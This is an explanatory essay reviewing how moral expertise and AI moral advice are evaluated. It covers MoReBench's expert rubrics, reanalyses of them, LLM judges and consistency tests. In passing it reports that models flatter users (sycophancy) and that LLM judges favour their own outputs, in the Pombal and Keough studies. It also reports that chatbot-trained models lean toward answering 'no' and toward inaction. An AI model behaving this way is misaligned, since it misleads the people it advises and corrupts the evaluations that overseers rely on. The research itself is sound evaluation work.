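Several leading twentieth-century philosophers denied that they had any special authority on how to act. A. J. Ayer thought moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false, so moral philosophy is neutral about conduct. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so an honest man isn't an expert in anything.

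In *Moral Experts*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) replied that caring is enough only in simple cases. Suppose a wealthy man overpays you, and you could either tell him or give the money to famine relief. Someone who cares about both honesty and charity still has to work out which should take priority. That means gathering facts, deciding which matter, combining them with a moral view and watching for self-interest. A person who knows the concepts and arguments, and has time to think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

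An ethicist who heard about the loan might ask separately whether the brother deserves help and whether his sister has a duty to provide it. Other readers treat these as one question.

Skill in argument doesn't always produce a verdict, though. In a later lecture, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) describes much of his work as showing that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn those who fail to save distant children at a similar cost. They can resolve the inconsistency by accepting a duty to the distant children or by denying the duty to the child in the pond. An ethicist might likewise show the sister that she would expect a second loan from her brother if their positions were reversed. She would then have to give up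 one of her beliefs, but she couldn't tell which from consistency alone.

Singer also points out that teachers of practical ethics grade essays on the quality of the argument, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. This is a good reason to let ethicists assess a model's reasoning, but a much weaker reason to use their verdicts as an answer key.

### What happens when experts disagree

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, explain why moral expertise is so hard to verify by comparing it with medical expertise. Dermatologists who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous can have it biopsied, and if they disagree about treatment, they can consult their profession's standards of care. Philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality itself, and no independent test settles who is right. Moral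 experts may therefore exist without anyone being able to identify them, because we would need the right answers to know who gives them.

In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority said that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, although they differed on what it consists of. This is weak evidence that training gives philosophers such expertise, since members of most professions think their training is worth something. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, argues more modestly that philosophers can help people make more informed choices, even if people still weigh the benefits and drawbacks differently.

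### Order effects in philosophers' judgments

Even without an answer key, researchers can test whether irrelevant details sway experts less than other people. Psychologists had shown that the order and wording of moral puzzles change lay people's answers. Some philosophers replied that these results were not evidence about trained judgment. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defense.

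In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) found that changing the order of hypothetical cases shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the comparison groups. They then looked for conditions that might protect experts from this effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

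Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save five people from a runaway boxcar. In the Switch version, someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the other version, someone pushes a person into the boxcar's path or drops them there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second.

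Philosophy professors who specialized in ethics were no less affected by the order of the cases. Of those who saw Switch first, 26% gave both actions the same rating, compared with 56% of those who saw it second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If a researcher used the specialists' majority view as the answer key, whether the key treated the two actions as morally equivalent would depend on which case the specialists had read first.

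Wording could also reverse the majority's choice. In another puzzle, a disease or nuclear accident threatens hundreds of people, and participants choose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would die, and 32% chose it when the same options gave the number who would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

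Asking people to reflect didn't reduce the effects. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these puzzles or already held stable opinions about them.

These results seriously weaken the case for using ethicists' quick verdicts. They do less to weaken the argument in *Moral Experts*, which concerns people with ample time to collect facts and think. Even in the reflection group, the median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds. The puzzles also leave out most of what makes a family quarrel hard to judge, and the experiments didn't test whether philosophers are better at finding gaps in arguments.

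### A system trained by one ethicist

MedEthEx, an early program for giving advice on medical ethics, illustrates how disagreement affects a standard made of experts' verdicts. As Schuster and Kilov describe it, one medical ethicist trains the program on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist rates how strongly four duties bear on each possible response: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. The ethicist then says which response is right. The program searches for a rule that reproduces all these judgments and applies it to new cases.

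MedEthEx needs one definite answer for each training case, so it can't learn from a case on which two ethicists disagree. Suppose we adapted it to family dilemmas and asked two ethicists about the loan. Both say that refusing does moderate harm to the brother and strongly respects the sister's right to decide what to do with her money, but one concludes that she may refuse and the other that she may not. No rule based on those ratings can reproduce both answers, because the ratings are the same.

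The developers could leave out one ethicist, but they would need a reason to trust the other. They could take a majority vote among many ethicists, but the result would depend on whom they recruited. A program trained by a single ethicist can at best predict what that ethicist would say, not judge the dilemma itself, and the same problem affects community votes.

### Verdicts, ratings and rubrics

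In a test of moral advice, ethicists can give verdicts on the dilemmas, rate the replies, or write rubrics that others use to grade the replies. Disagreement among them is the biggest problem for verdicts, because an ethicist who blames the sister in a family dilemma and one who doesn't would mark the same reply in opposite ways.

Ratings suffer less if ethicists can do what good teachers do and reward a strong argument for a conclusion they reject. They may not always manage it. An ethicist who thinks family duties outweigh almost everything else could easily find a defense of the sister shallow. Narrower questions make this less likely. For MoReBench, Chiu and colleagues had two experts read replies by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to 100 dilemmas and decide independently whether each reply met each point in a rubric. The experts' kappa was 0.75, compared with only 0.32 for the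 annotators who chose what to do in the DailyDilemmas cases. Different people answered the two sets of questions, but we would expect this gap if it is much easier to agree on whether a reply mentions the unpaid rent than on how much the rent matters. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the experts would agree on which replies were good.

Disagreement among ethicists affects rubrics the least, because ethicists with different views about the sister can still agree that a good answer should consider the rent and the misspent loan. They disagree somewhat about how much each point is worth, but this changes an answer's score by degrees rather than making a right answer wrong.

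### How MoReBench works

Chiu and colleagues presented MoReBench at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It has 1,000 scenarios, whose rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total. In 58.6% of the scenarios a person needs advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide for itself. Many come from existing collections of dilemmas, and language models rewrote some of them to make the choice harder.

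The 53 experts who wrote the rubrics had more varied training than the word "philosophers" suggests. About 64% had a doctorate, some of them in law, and the rest had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. About 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a nonzero weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 means a reply that misses the point is fundamentally flawed, and −3 marks an error that makes the reply actively harmful or invalidates its reasoning. The criteria cover five areas: identifying what matters, reasoning clearly, connecting the considerations logically, helping the person choose, and avoiding harmful advice. A second expert then edited the rubric, and the research team checked it.

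Two instructions were meant to keep the writers' own moral views out of the rubrics. Criteria had to fit most good replies, not just one line of argument, and reviewers had to remove claims that a substantial share of moral philosophers reject. On a rubric for the loan, reviewers could keep "considers whether the misspent loan is a reason to refuse" but would probably have to remove "says that the misspent loan ends her duty to help". This makes the rubric fairer to both sides, but it can't be used to judge which consideration should prevail.

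A reply earns a criterion's weight by making a point with a positive weight or avoiding one with a negative weight:

score = 100 × (positive weights earned + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

Here is an invented four-line rubric for the loan, applied to three replies. The first two both discuss the misspent loan and the rent, but then the first clears the sister and the second blames her. The third says only "You did nothing wrong."

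| Criterion | Weight | Clears her, with reasons | Blames her, with reasons | "You did nothing wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers whether the misspent loan is a reason to refuse | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Considers what happens if the brother can't pay his rent | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suggests a way to help without lending him cash | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells her to expose him to the whole family | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
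| Score | | 8/9 = 89 | 8/9 = 89 | 3/9 = 33 |

The two reasoned replies get the same score despite their opposite verdicts. The third gets 33 just for avoiding the harmful suggestion. This effect is smaller in MoReBench itself, where negative criteria carry only about 10% of the total weight.

Disagreement about how to weight the criteria matters less than disagreement about verdicts would. For example, a reply that considers the misspent loan but not the rent, and makes neither suggestion, scores 67. It would score 56 if another ethicist swapped the weights of the first two criteria.

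Chiu and colleagues made a companion set of 150 scenarios, each with a rubric based on one of five moral theories. Fixing the theory removes the disagreement between theories, but the score then measures how well a model argues from the assigned theory, such as Kant's, whether or not that theory is right.

The main test graded the reasoning that 14 models wrote before replying. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about connecting considerations logically. Larger models didn't consistently do better than smaller ones from the same company.

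### Do the rubrics favor one conclusion?

Chiu and colleagues had experts write arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. One group wrote a low-, a medium- and a high-quality argument for a conclusion assigned at random. Another group wrote a high-quality argument for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of high-quality arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily produce.

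The averages are reassuring, but they can't show that individual rubrics are neutral. If every rubric gave 20 extra points to one of the two conclusions, the averages would still be roughly equal, because the first group's conclusions were random and each group would have the favored one about half the time. Comparing the two scores within each dilemma would reveal such a bias. For now, the best evidence of neutrality is the content of the rubrics. The rubric for a dilemma about a Himalayan expedition, for example, gives 3 points for reaching a clear conclusion, whether to continue or turn back, and deducts points for claiming that either option is universally correct.

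### When models write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar argue that MoReBench makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are, because it compares two different tasks. The experts listed everything a good answer might consider, while the models just answered the dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar therefore had each model do the experts' task and write its own rubric for each of 100 dilemmas. A model judge then checked whether each point in the human rubric also appeared in the model's. The table compares this coverage with the scores of the models' open answers to the same dilemmas.

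| Model | Score of its open answers | Coverage by its own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points by weight, so their lower scores on open answers don't show that they were unaware of the points they left out. An answer can also be good without mentioning every relevant point. We wouldn't expect someone to list 20 considerations if a friend asked them the sister's question over coffee.

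The last four rows make the result less impressive. The models in them are small and old, yet all of them covered more than 80% of the points, and LLaMA 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models know a lot about morality. It may also mean that the task is easy. A list earns credit for every point it shares with the experts' list and loses nothing for bad ones, so a long list of general considerations could do well. Scoring a rubric written for a different dilemma would test this. If it also covered 60% or 70% of the points, most of the models' success would come from advice that fits almost any case.

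The coverage test also counts negative criteria differently for open answers and rubrics. A model's open answer gets credit for not telling the sister to expose her brother, while its rubric gets credit only if it lists that suggestion as a mistake. The difference between the two columns is therefore not a pure measure of what models know but leave out.

Zhu and Lazar compared the experts' rubrics with those of 11 models on the 100 dilemmas where the experts had the most unmatched points. Summed across the models, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in the experts'. But much of the models' surplus concerned how to present an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts had slightly more unmatched points than the models, 917 against 878.

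### Were the experts' rubrics too specific?

Zhu and Lazar also checked whether the experts had followed the rule that a criterion should fit most good replies. GPT-5.4 reviewed all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios and rewrote those it flagged as too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro approved or replaced the new versions. They changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

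Some of the original criteria were clearly too narrow. One criterion, for a dilemma about refusing medication, required the answer to explain that refusal would leave the therapist "with an unclear path forward". A thoughtful reply could easily leave that out. The new version requires the answer to cover the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on future treatment.

But the 44% comes from a strict judge. When Zhu and Lazar had three models apply the rule to a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 found that more of the human criteria broke it than either of the others did. All three agreed that the rule was broken for only 23.8% of the human criteria, compared with 5.8% of the criteria written by models. The experts therefore do seem to have followed the instruction less closely, but the judges were also language models and may have favored criteria phrased the way models write.

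The 18.4-point increase also came partly from removing unfair demands and partly from making the criteria more general, which makes them easier to meet even when the originals were fair. On the rewritten criteria, five models that had earned 52% to 59% of the credit earned 94% to 96%. The small model Gemma 3 4B gained about as much as GPT-5.4 and finished within a point of it. A test on which nearly every model does well may be fairer, but it is less useful for comparing how well models reason. Researchers could check for leniency by rescoring the deliberately poor arguments that experts wrote for MoReBench. If those scores also rose by 18 points, the new rubrics would mostly be more lenient.

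### How far does this vindicate the models?

The reanalysis is evidence against the charge that the models don't know which considerations matter, but it doesn't show that they use those considerations well. A model could list both the misspent loan and the rent on a rubric, then leave the rent out of its reply and tell the sister to refuse. She would see only the reply. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric and writing a sound answer are different abilities, and that their method can't show whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

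The coverage figures also lack a human comparison. In MoReBench, the second expert edited the first expert's rubric instead of writing a separate one, so we don't know how much of one ethicist's rubric another would reproduce. If that share were 80%, the leading models would already match the experts on this task, but if it were 98%, they would be well behind.

The arguments that experts wrote for the neutrality check could offer a comparison for open answers, but an inconsistency in Chiu and colleagues' paper makes them hard to use. The text describes scores from 0 to 100, while the printed formula subtracts the weight of failed criteria and gives scores from −1 to 1. If the experts' scores of 0.53 and 0.55 mean 53 and 55 out of 100, their best arguments scored below the 63 to 75 that models earned on the original rubrics in the reanalysis. If the scores come from the printed formula, they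 correspond to about 77 out of 100, slightly above every model.

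## Can a language model grade moral advice?

Testing one model on MoReBench's 500 public scenarios takes more than 11,000 checks of its replies against rubrics, so Chiu and colleagues used another language model to do the checking.

A model can judge advice in three ways, each of which leaves more of the moral judgment to the model than the one before. Suppose a reply tells the sister that her refusal was fair, because her brother spent the first loan on a holiday, but that she could pay his landlord directly. A judge that extracts the verdict only has to recognize that the reply calls her refusal fair. A judge that checks a rubric might have to decide whether the reply considers what happens if the brother can't pay his rent, and whether mentioning the landlord is enough. A judge that rates the whole reply from 1 to 5 has to decide for itself what good advice is and how much the rent matters.

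### Turning a reply into a verdict

Asking models for one-word verdicts would make the first job unnecessary, but such verdicts can mislead. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on 20 classic dilemmas about subjects such as assisted suicide and overcrowded lifeboats. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning answered "no" more than 90% of the time both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the action.

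Huang therefore also had models state their decisions in their own words. Two judge models from different developers then recorded which of two options each reply chose, if any. They gave the same label to 99.3% of the replies that both scored (kappa 0.985). They agreed on the option in all 22,471 replies that both judged to have chosen one. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had chosen an option.

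To check the judges against a human, Huang labeled 120 replies blind, deliberately oversampling hard cases. When Huang and a judge both found a commitment in a reply, they agreed on its direction every time for one judge and 98.8% of the time for the other. They agreed less often on whether a reply contained a commitment at all, 88% of the time with one judge (kappa 0.80) and 78% with the other (kappa 0.66). The human labels all came from one person, and agreement on ordinary replies is probably higher because the sample favored hard cases.

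The boundary hardly mattered for Huang's results, because both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of replies. But the models were choosing between two stated options, and at least one prompt included the instruction "You must decide." Models hedge more often when they give advice. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, they withheld judgment in about a fifth of replies.

Suppose a model writes 100 replies to the sister, of which 40 clear her, 20 blame her, and 40 sympathize with her but say both sides have a point. A judge that counts sympathy as clearing her would report that 80% of the replies clear her. A stricter judge would leave out the hedged replies and report 40 out of 60, or 67%. Since 62% of readers clear her, the model is off by 18 percentage points according to the first judge and 5 according to the second. Researchers can avoid this discrepancy by reporting hedged replies as a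 separate category, as Huang does.

### Checking a rubric point by point

Chiu and colleagues tested model judges on the second job using replies that two experts had already checked against the rubrics, agreeing with a kappa of 0.75. They picked one of the experts' labels at random as the correct answers for 7,176 checks, then scored each judge with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "met", precision is the share of points the judge marked as met that the expert also marked as met. Recall is the share of points the expert marked as met that the judge also marked as met.

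F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a rubric has 20 points. The expert marks 10 as met and the judge marks 8, including 6 that the expert also marked. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is 0.67. The same calculation for "not met" gives an F1 of 0.73. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.70.

Chiu and colleagues calculated five macro-F1 scores for each judge: one for each of the three models whose replies were graded, one for the advice dilemmas and one for the AI-decision dilemmas. They ranked judges by the lowest of the five, so that good grading of one model couldn't make up for poor grading of another. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.5 out of 100. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 76.3 at about one eightieth of the cost, and the researchers used it for the main test.

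These scores can be compared with the experts' kappa because macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2 when both judges mark the same share of points as met. The experts' kappa of 0.75 then corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 88, and GPT-5's score of 77.5 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5 because its figure is the lowest of five. Still, the best model judge seems to have agreed with an expert noticeably less than the experts agreed with each other.

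At this level of accuracy, a judge mislabels roughly one point in five. If the errors are random, many cancel out over hundreds of dilemmas, and the judge can still rank models sensibly. Some evidence suggests that a judge can tell good reasoning from bad. When gpt-oss-120b graded the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality arguments, the three groups got significantly different scores.

Consistent grading errors don't cancel out. For example, a judge that gives full credit for any mention of the rent will favor replies that mention everything briefly. Even with accurate grading, longer replies have more chances to make each point. Chiu and colleagues therefore report a second score, which is the first multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of the model's replies in characters. This correction is harsh because a model that averages 2,000 characters loses half its score even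 if every sentence was useful.

Expert guidance can greatly improve a model judge's agreement with experts, although the clearest figures come from a different task, identifying bad sources in AI-written answers. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a judge built with experts' guidance reached a kappa of 0.79 against the experts on this task. Two AI agents that wrote their own rubrics from only a short task description reached 0.30 and 0.03. Whether a source is reliable is easier to settle than whether advice to the sister is good, so we can't assume that guidance would help as much in judging the advice.

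### Rating a whole reply

Overall ratings are the hardest to check because people often disagree about them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people and a model judge used the same five-point scale to rate the logical quality of recommendations on value-laden scenarios. The criteria included whether the stated reason used facts from the scenario and supported the recommendation. The judge's kappa with a human reader was 0.212, about twice the 0.101 between two human readers.

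A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if its ratings are steadier than theirs. Suppose each person's rating combines a shared standard with random noise. Even a judge that applied the shared standard perfectly would then reach a kappa of only about √0.101, or 0.32, with any one person, so 0.212 is a respectable result. But the shared standard would account for only about a tenth of the variation in people's ratings, so matching it is weak evidence that a reply is good.

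Experts agree more about the quality of arguments, and models can match them fairly well. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares a 31-billion-parameter model judge with three experts, using a measure of how similarly they rank arguments (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). The judge scored 0.45 to 0.47 with each expert, and the experts scored 0.43 to 0.55 with one another. However, swapping the order of two arguments changed the judge's choice 16.6% of the time when people rated them almost equally, compared with 2.6% when people had the strongest preference. Two careful replies to the sister are likely to be close in quality, so researchers should run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed choice as a tie.

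A judge may also prefer a reply because of its verdict. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, using questions without an agreed answer, including 100 evenly split AITA anecdotes from Scruples. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, first answered the questions and could call them debatable. Each model then compared two short arguments for opposite answers, written by another copy of the same model, and could declare a tie. On the moral dilemmas, ties were 34 to 69 percentage points less common than neutral answers.

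When the models scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, equal scores were 13 percentage points more common than neutral answers for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 58 percentage points less common for Mistral 7B. A model that calls a dilemma debatable may therefore still pick a winner when it judges the arguments, especially in a direct comparison.

A judge may pick a reply because its argument is better rather than because the judge favors that side. Radharapu and colleagues also found that judges often based their decisions on reasoning and presentation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a judge many pairs of replies that experts consider equally good, with one reply in each pair clearing the poster and the other blaming them. If the replies that clear the poster usually win, the judge is grading the verdict along with the advice.

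### Using several models as the standard

Researchers can pool several models' opinions instead of relying on one judge, then score each model against the pooled opinion. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 42,501 summarized AITA posts in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. Each model rated how acceptable the narrator's behavior was, from 0 to 1, under five views of morality: justice, virtue, deontology (following duties and rules), utilitarianism (producing the greatest total benefit) and common sense.

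A simple average gives every model the same weight, so models that give extreme scores move it more than models that give cautious ones. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a fake model that scored every post 0 or 1 at random. Suppose four real models rate the sister's refusal at 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Their average is 0.525, so the group verdict is that the refusal is acceptable. If the fake model adds a 1, the average rises to 0.62 and the verdict stands, but if it adds a 0, the average falls to 0.42 and the verdict becomes unacceptable. With four real models, the fake one decides every case in which their average lies between 0.375 and 0.625, and it appears to agree with the group in those cases because its own score determined the verdict.

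Yuan and colleagues' alternative estimates how informative each model is. It assumes that every post has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, and proceeds in steps:

1. For each model, start with a guess about the average and spread of its scores on acceptable posts and on unacceptable ones.
2. Use these to calculate the probability that each post is acceptable. If *A* is the likelihood of all the models' scores for an acceptable post and *U* is their likelihood for an unacceptable one, the probability is *A* / (*A* + *U*).
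3. Use the new probabilities to re-estimate each model's averages and spreads.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

A model has more influence on the pooled opinion when its scores differ clearly between the two groups of posts. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.66 on posts the method classified as acceptable and 0.42 on the others, while Llama 2 13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40. Random scores average about the same in both groups, so they have almost no influence. The table gives agreement with the pooled opinion as F1 out of 100, after adding the fake model to four real ones.

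| View of morality | Simple average: best real model | Simple average: random scores | Weighted method: best real model | Weighted method: random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 74.5 | 80.9 | 88.7 | 55.6 |
| Virtue | 67.0 | 72.0 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| Deontology | 57.9 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 49.6 |
| Utilitarianism | 61.6 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 47.4 |
| Common sense | 59.4 | 75.2 | 81.8 | 41.8 |

On all five views, the random scores agreed with the group better than any real model did under simple averaging. The weighted method fixed this, but it measures a model's reliability by how well its scores fit a common pattern, so it can't distinguish shared insight from shared error. If most of the models excuse the person telling the story, the method will treat that leaning as a sign of reliability and give less weight to a model that doesn't share it.

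Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the consensus contains moral knowledge. They trained Llama 2 13B's internal representations of the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" to fit the pooled opinion, and its F1 on deontology rose from 37.7 to 59.0. When they instead used the pooled opinion of four Llama models that agreed poorly with each other, the trained model's scores fell. This suggests that the first group's consensus had a pattern a model could learn, but that pattern could be a consistent bias, which a model can learn as easily as moral knowledge.

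On 400 posts, the models' pooled opinion matched human judgments 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, compared with 50% by chance. The match rose to 68% and 78% on posts that people called totally moral or totally immoral. The models are old, and people disagree about such posts too, so the low match doesn't show that the models were wrong. Even so, a consensus of models can't replace human judgments without a separate check.

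### When the judge resembles the model it grades

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output over that of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it alongside preferences for a reply's position, length and sentiment. It is hard to measure because the judge's own text may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

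Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by using tasks that a program can check, such as writing without commas or producing code that passes a test. They measured how often a judge passed a reply on a point the reply had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own replies by the rate for unrelated models' replies. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

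On the coding tasks, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those tasks, at 97%, so its high ratio is based on a small number of errors. On the writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant. Clear criteria therefore don't reliably prevent self-preference.

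Their third test, HealthBench, is closer to personal advice. It uses rubrics for medical conversations, including criteria about tone and communication. No program can check these, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. The bias was greater for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, and greater for criteria with negative weights than for those with positive ones. But several judges graded their own replies more harshly than others'. On the writing instructions, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

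MoReBench may have the same problem, since its judge, gpt-oss-120b, and some of the models it grades come from OpenAI. Reporting the lowest F1 guards against a judge that grades one model's replies badly, but F1 doesn't show whether the errors help or hurt that model. Chiu and colleagues could check this by using the experts' labels to count how often the judge wrongly passed each model's failures.

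*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) shows how hard it is to rule out circularity when the judge gives overall ratings. This independent audit used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to rate 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models, including itself, for sycophancy, or pleasing the user at the expense of honesty. Some prompts asked the models to approve of something wrong the user had already done. The judge gave its own replies the best average score.

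Keough found no sign that the judge was lenient. It rated replies from its own generation of models as slightly more sycophantic, and DeepSeek V3, a judge from another developer, gave scores 0.34 points lower on a five-point scale. The two judges had 93.3% weighted agreement, but their scores correlated at only 0.30 to 0.70. Most replies scored near the bottom of the scale, which makes high agreement easy. Because all the graded models were Gemini models, the audit couldn't test whether the judge favored them over competitors.

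Agreement between judges from different developers is better evidence than agreement within one family, but it is still weak if their training gave them similar leanings. Suppose two judges grade 100 replies and both pass the same 20 bad ones because both score reassuring replies too highly. They could agree with each other on all 100 but with careful human readers on only 80, and adding a third judge with the same leaning wouldn't reveal the errors.

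To expose a leaning that judges share, researchers need people to grade a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree, as well as replies with uncertain ratings. Keough, three family members and one other person rated the 73 replies on which the judge's repeated ratings had varied most. The judge's kappa with their consensus was 0.78, which Keough treats only as a consistency check. Choosing uncertain cases is a sensible way to find random errors, but it misses errors that a judge makes consistently. If a judge always gave top marks to replies telling the sister she had nothing to think about, people would never check those replies.

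## Can advice be graded without a verdict to match?

A community vote, an ethicist's verdict and a consensus of models each supply an answer for a model to match. Snoswell and colleagues propose testing instead whether a model is reasonable, which is roughly what people expect of one another when they disagree about right and wrong. They consider an adviser reasonable if it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. The idea comes from Rawls. People who can't settle what is right still have to cooperate, which is easier when they can predict how an adviser will respond to reasons and can guard against its errors.

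### Who decides what is reasonable?

Someone has to set the limits of the acceptable range. In the loan dilemma, "at fault" and "not at fault" would both fall within it, so every model would pass and the test wouldn't separate careful models from careless ones. The range affects grades only in cases near its limits, such as when the sister takes her brother's rent money, and the grader again needs a reference standard to judge those cases.

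Accepting any verdict that at least 10% of readers give is still a community vote, with a lower bar than a majority, and it can still go wrong by chance. If 8% of all readers would blame a poster, a sample of 100 will contain at least 10 of them more than a quarter of the time, and blaming the poster will then count as reasonable. Ethicists could draw the line by argument, but the standard would then be their judgment. The proposal still shrinks the problem, because the standard is needed only for the extreme cases.

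Someone also has to judge whether the reasons given for advice are adequate. Snoswell and colleagues suggest breaking a justification into steps and comparing the model with expert humans at each one, which moves the expert standard from the verdict to the reasoning. Grading mistakes also requires someone to identify them first. Some can be found by checking the advice against the story, such as the claim that the sister is the one behind on her rent. But it takes judgment to decide whether it is understandable to assume that she can easily afford a second loan.

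Grading advice for consistency requires the least outside input, because the grader has to decide which cases are alike but not which verdict is right. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 28 test for consistency.

### Opposite questions

The simplest consistency test is to ask the same question in opposite ways. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on it? Anyone who answers "no" to both has contradicted themselves, whatever the right answer is. The questions must be true opposites, though. An adviser could tell the sister, without contradiction, that she wouldn't be wrong to refuse the loan and wouldn't be wrong to grant it.

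Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned toward "no" in this way. They saw it both in realistic dilemmas from research and history and in everyday ones adapted from Reddit posts, which they also gave to 491 people. Switching between the two wordings moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. These models date from 2024, but Huang's later test of yes-or-no answers found the same leaning in at least one newer model.

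The models also favored doing nothing more strongly than people did. This is a different kind of finding, because an adviser who always recommends inaction is consistent. Calling this preference a bias requires either a moral argument or a human baseline, and Cheung and colleagues compared the models with people.

Both tendencies probably come from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, while the raw version and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Chatbot training relies heavily on people's ratings of replies, and a rater who sees one reply at a time can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

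Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

### Retelling the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the story instead of the question. They took 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 and had a model produce 11 altered versions of each. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged every version using the forum's five labels. They counted a verdict as changed if it differed from the one the same model gave most often in three runs on the original post.

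| Kind of change | What it might look like for the loan | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Mention that the day was warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cue | Add that everyone the sister asked thinks she was right | 10.8% |
| Change of viewpoint | Tell the story in the third person, with her as "the main person" | 24.3% |

Across all 11 alterations, 12.4% of verdicts changed. In 58% of those cases, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse, so about 7% of all verdicts changed in a way that would matter to the person asking.

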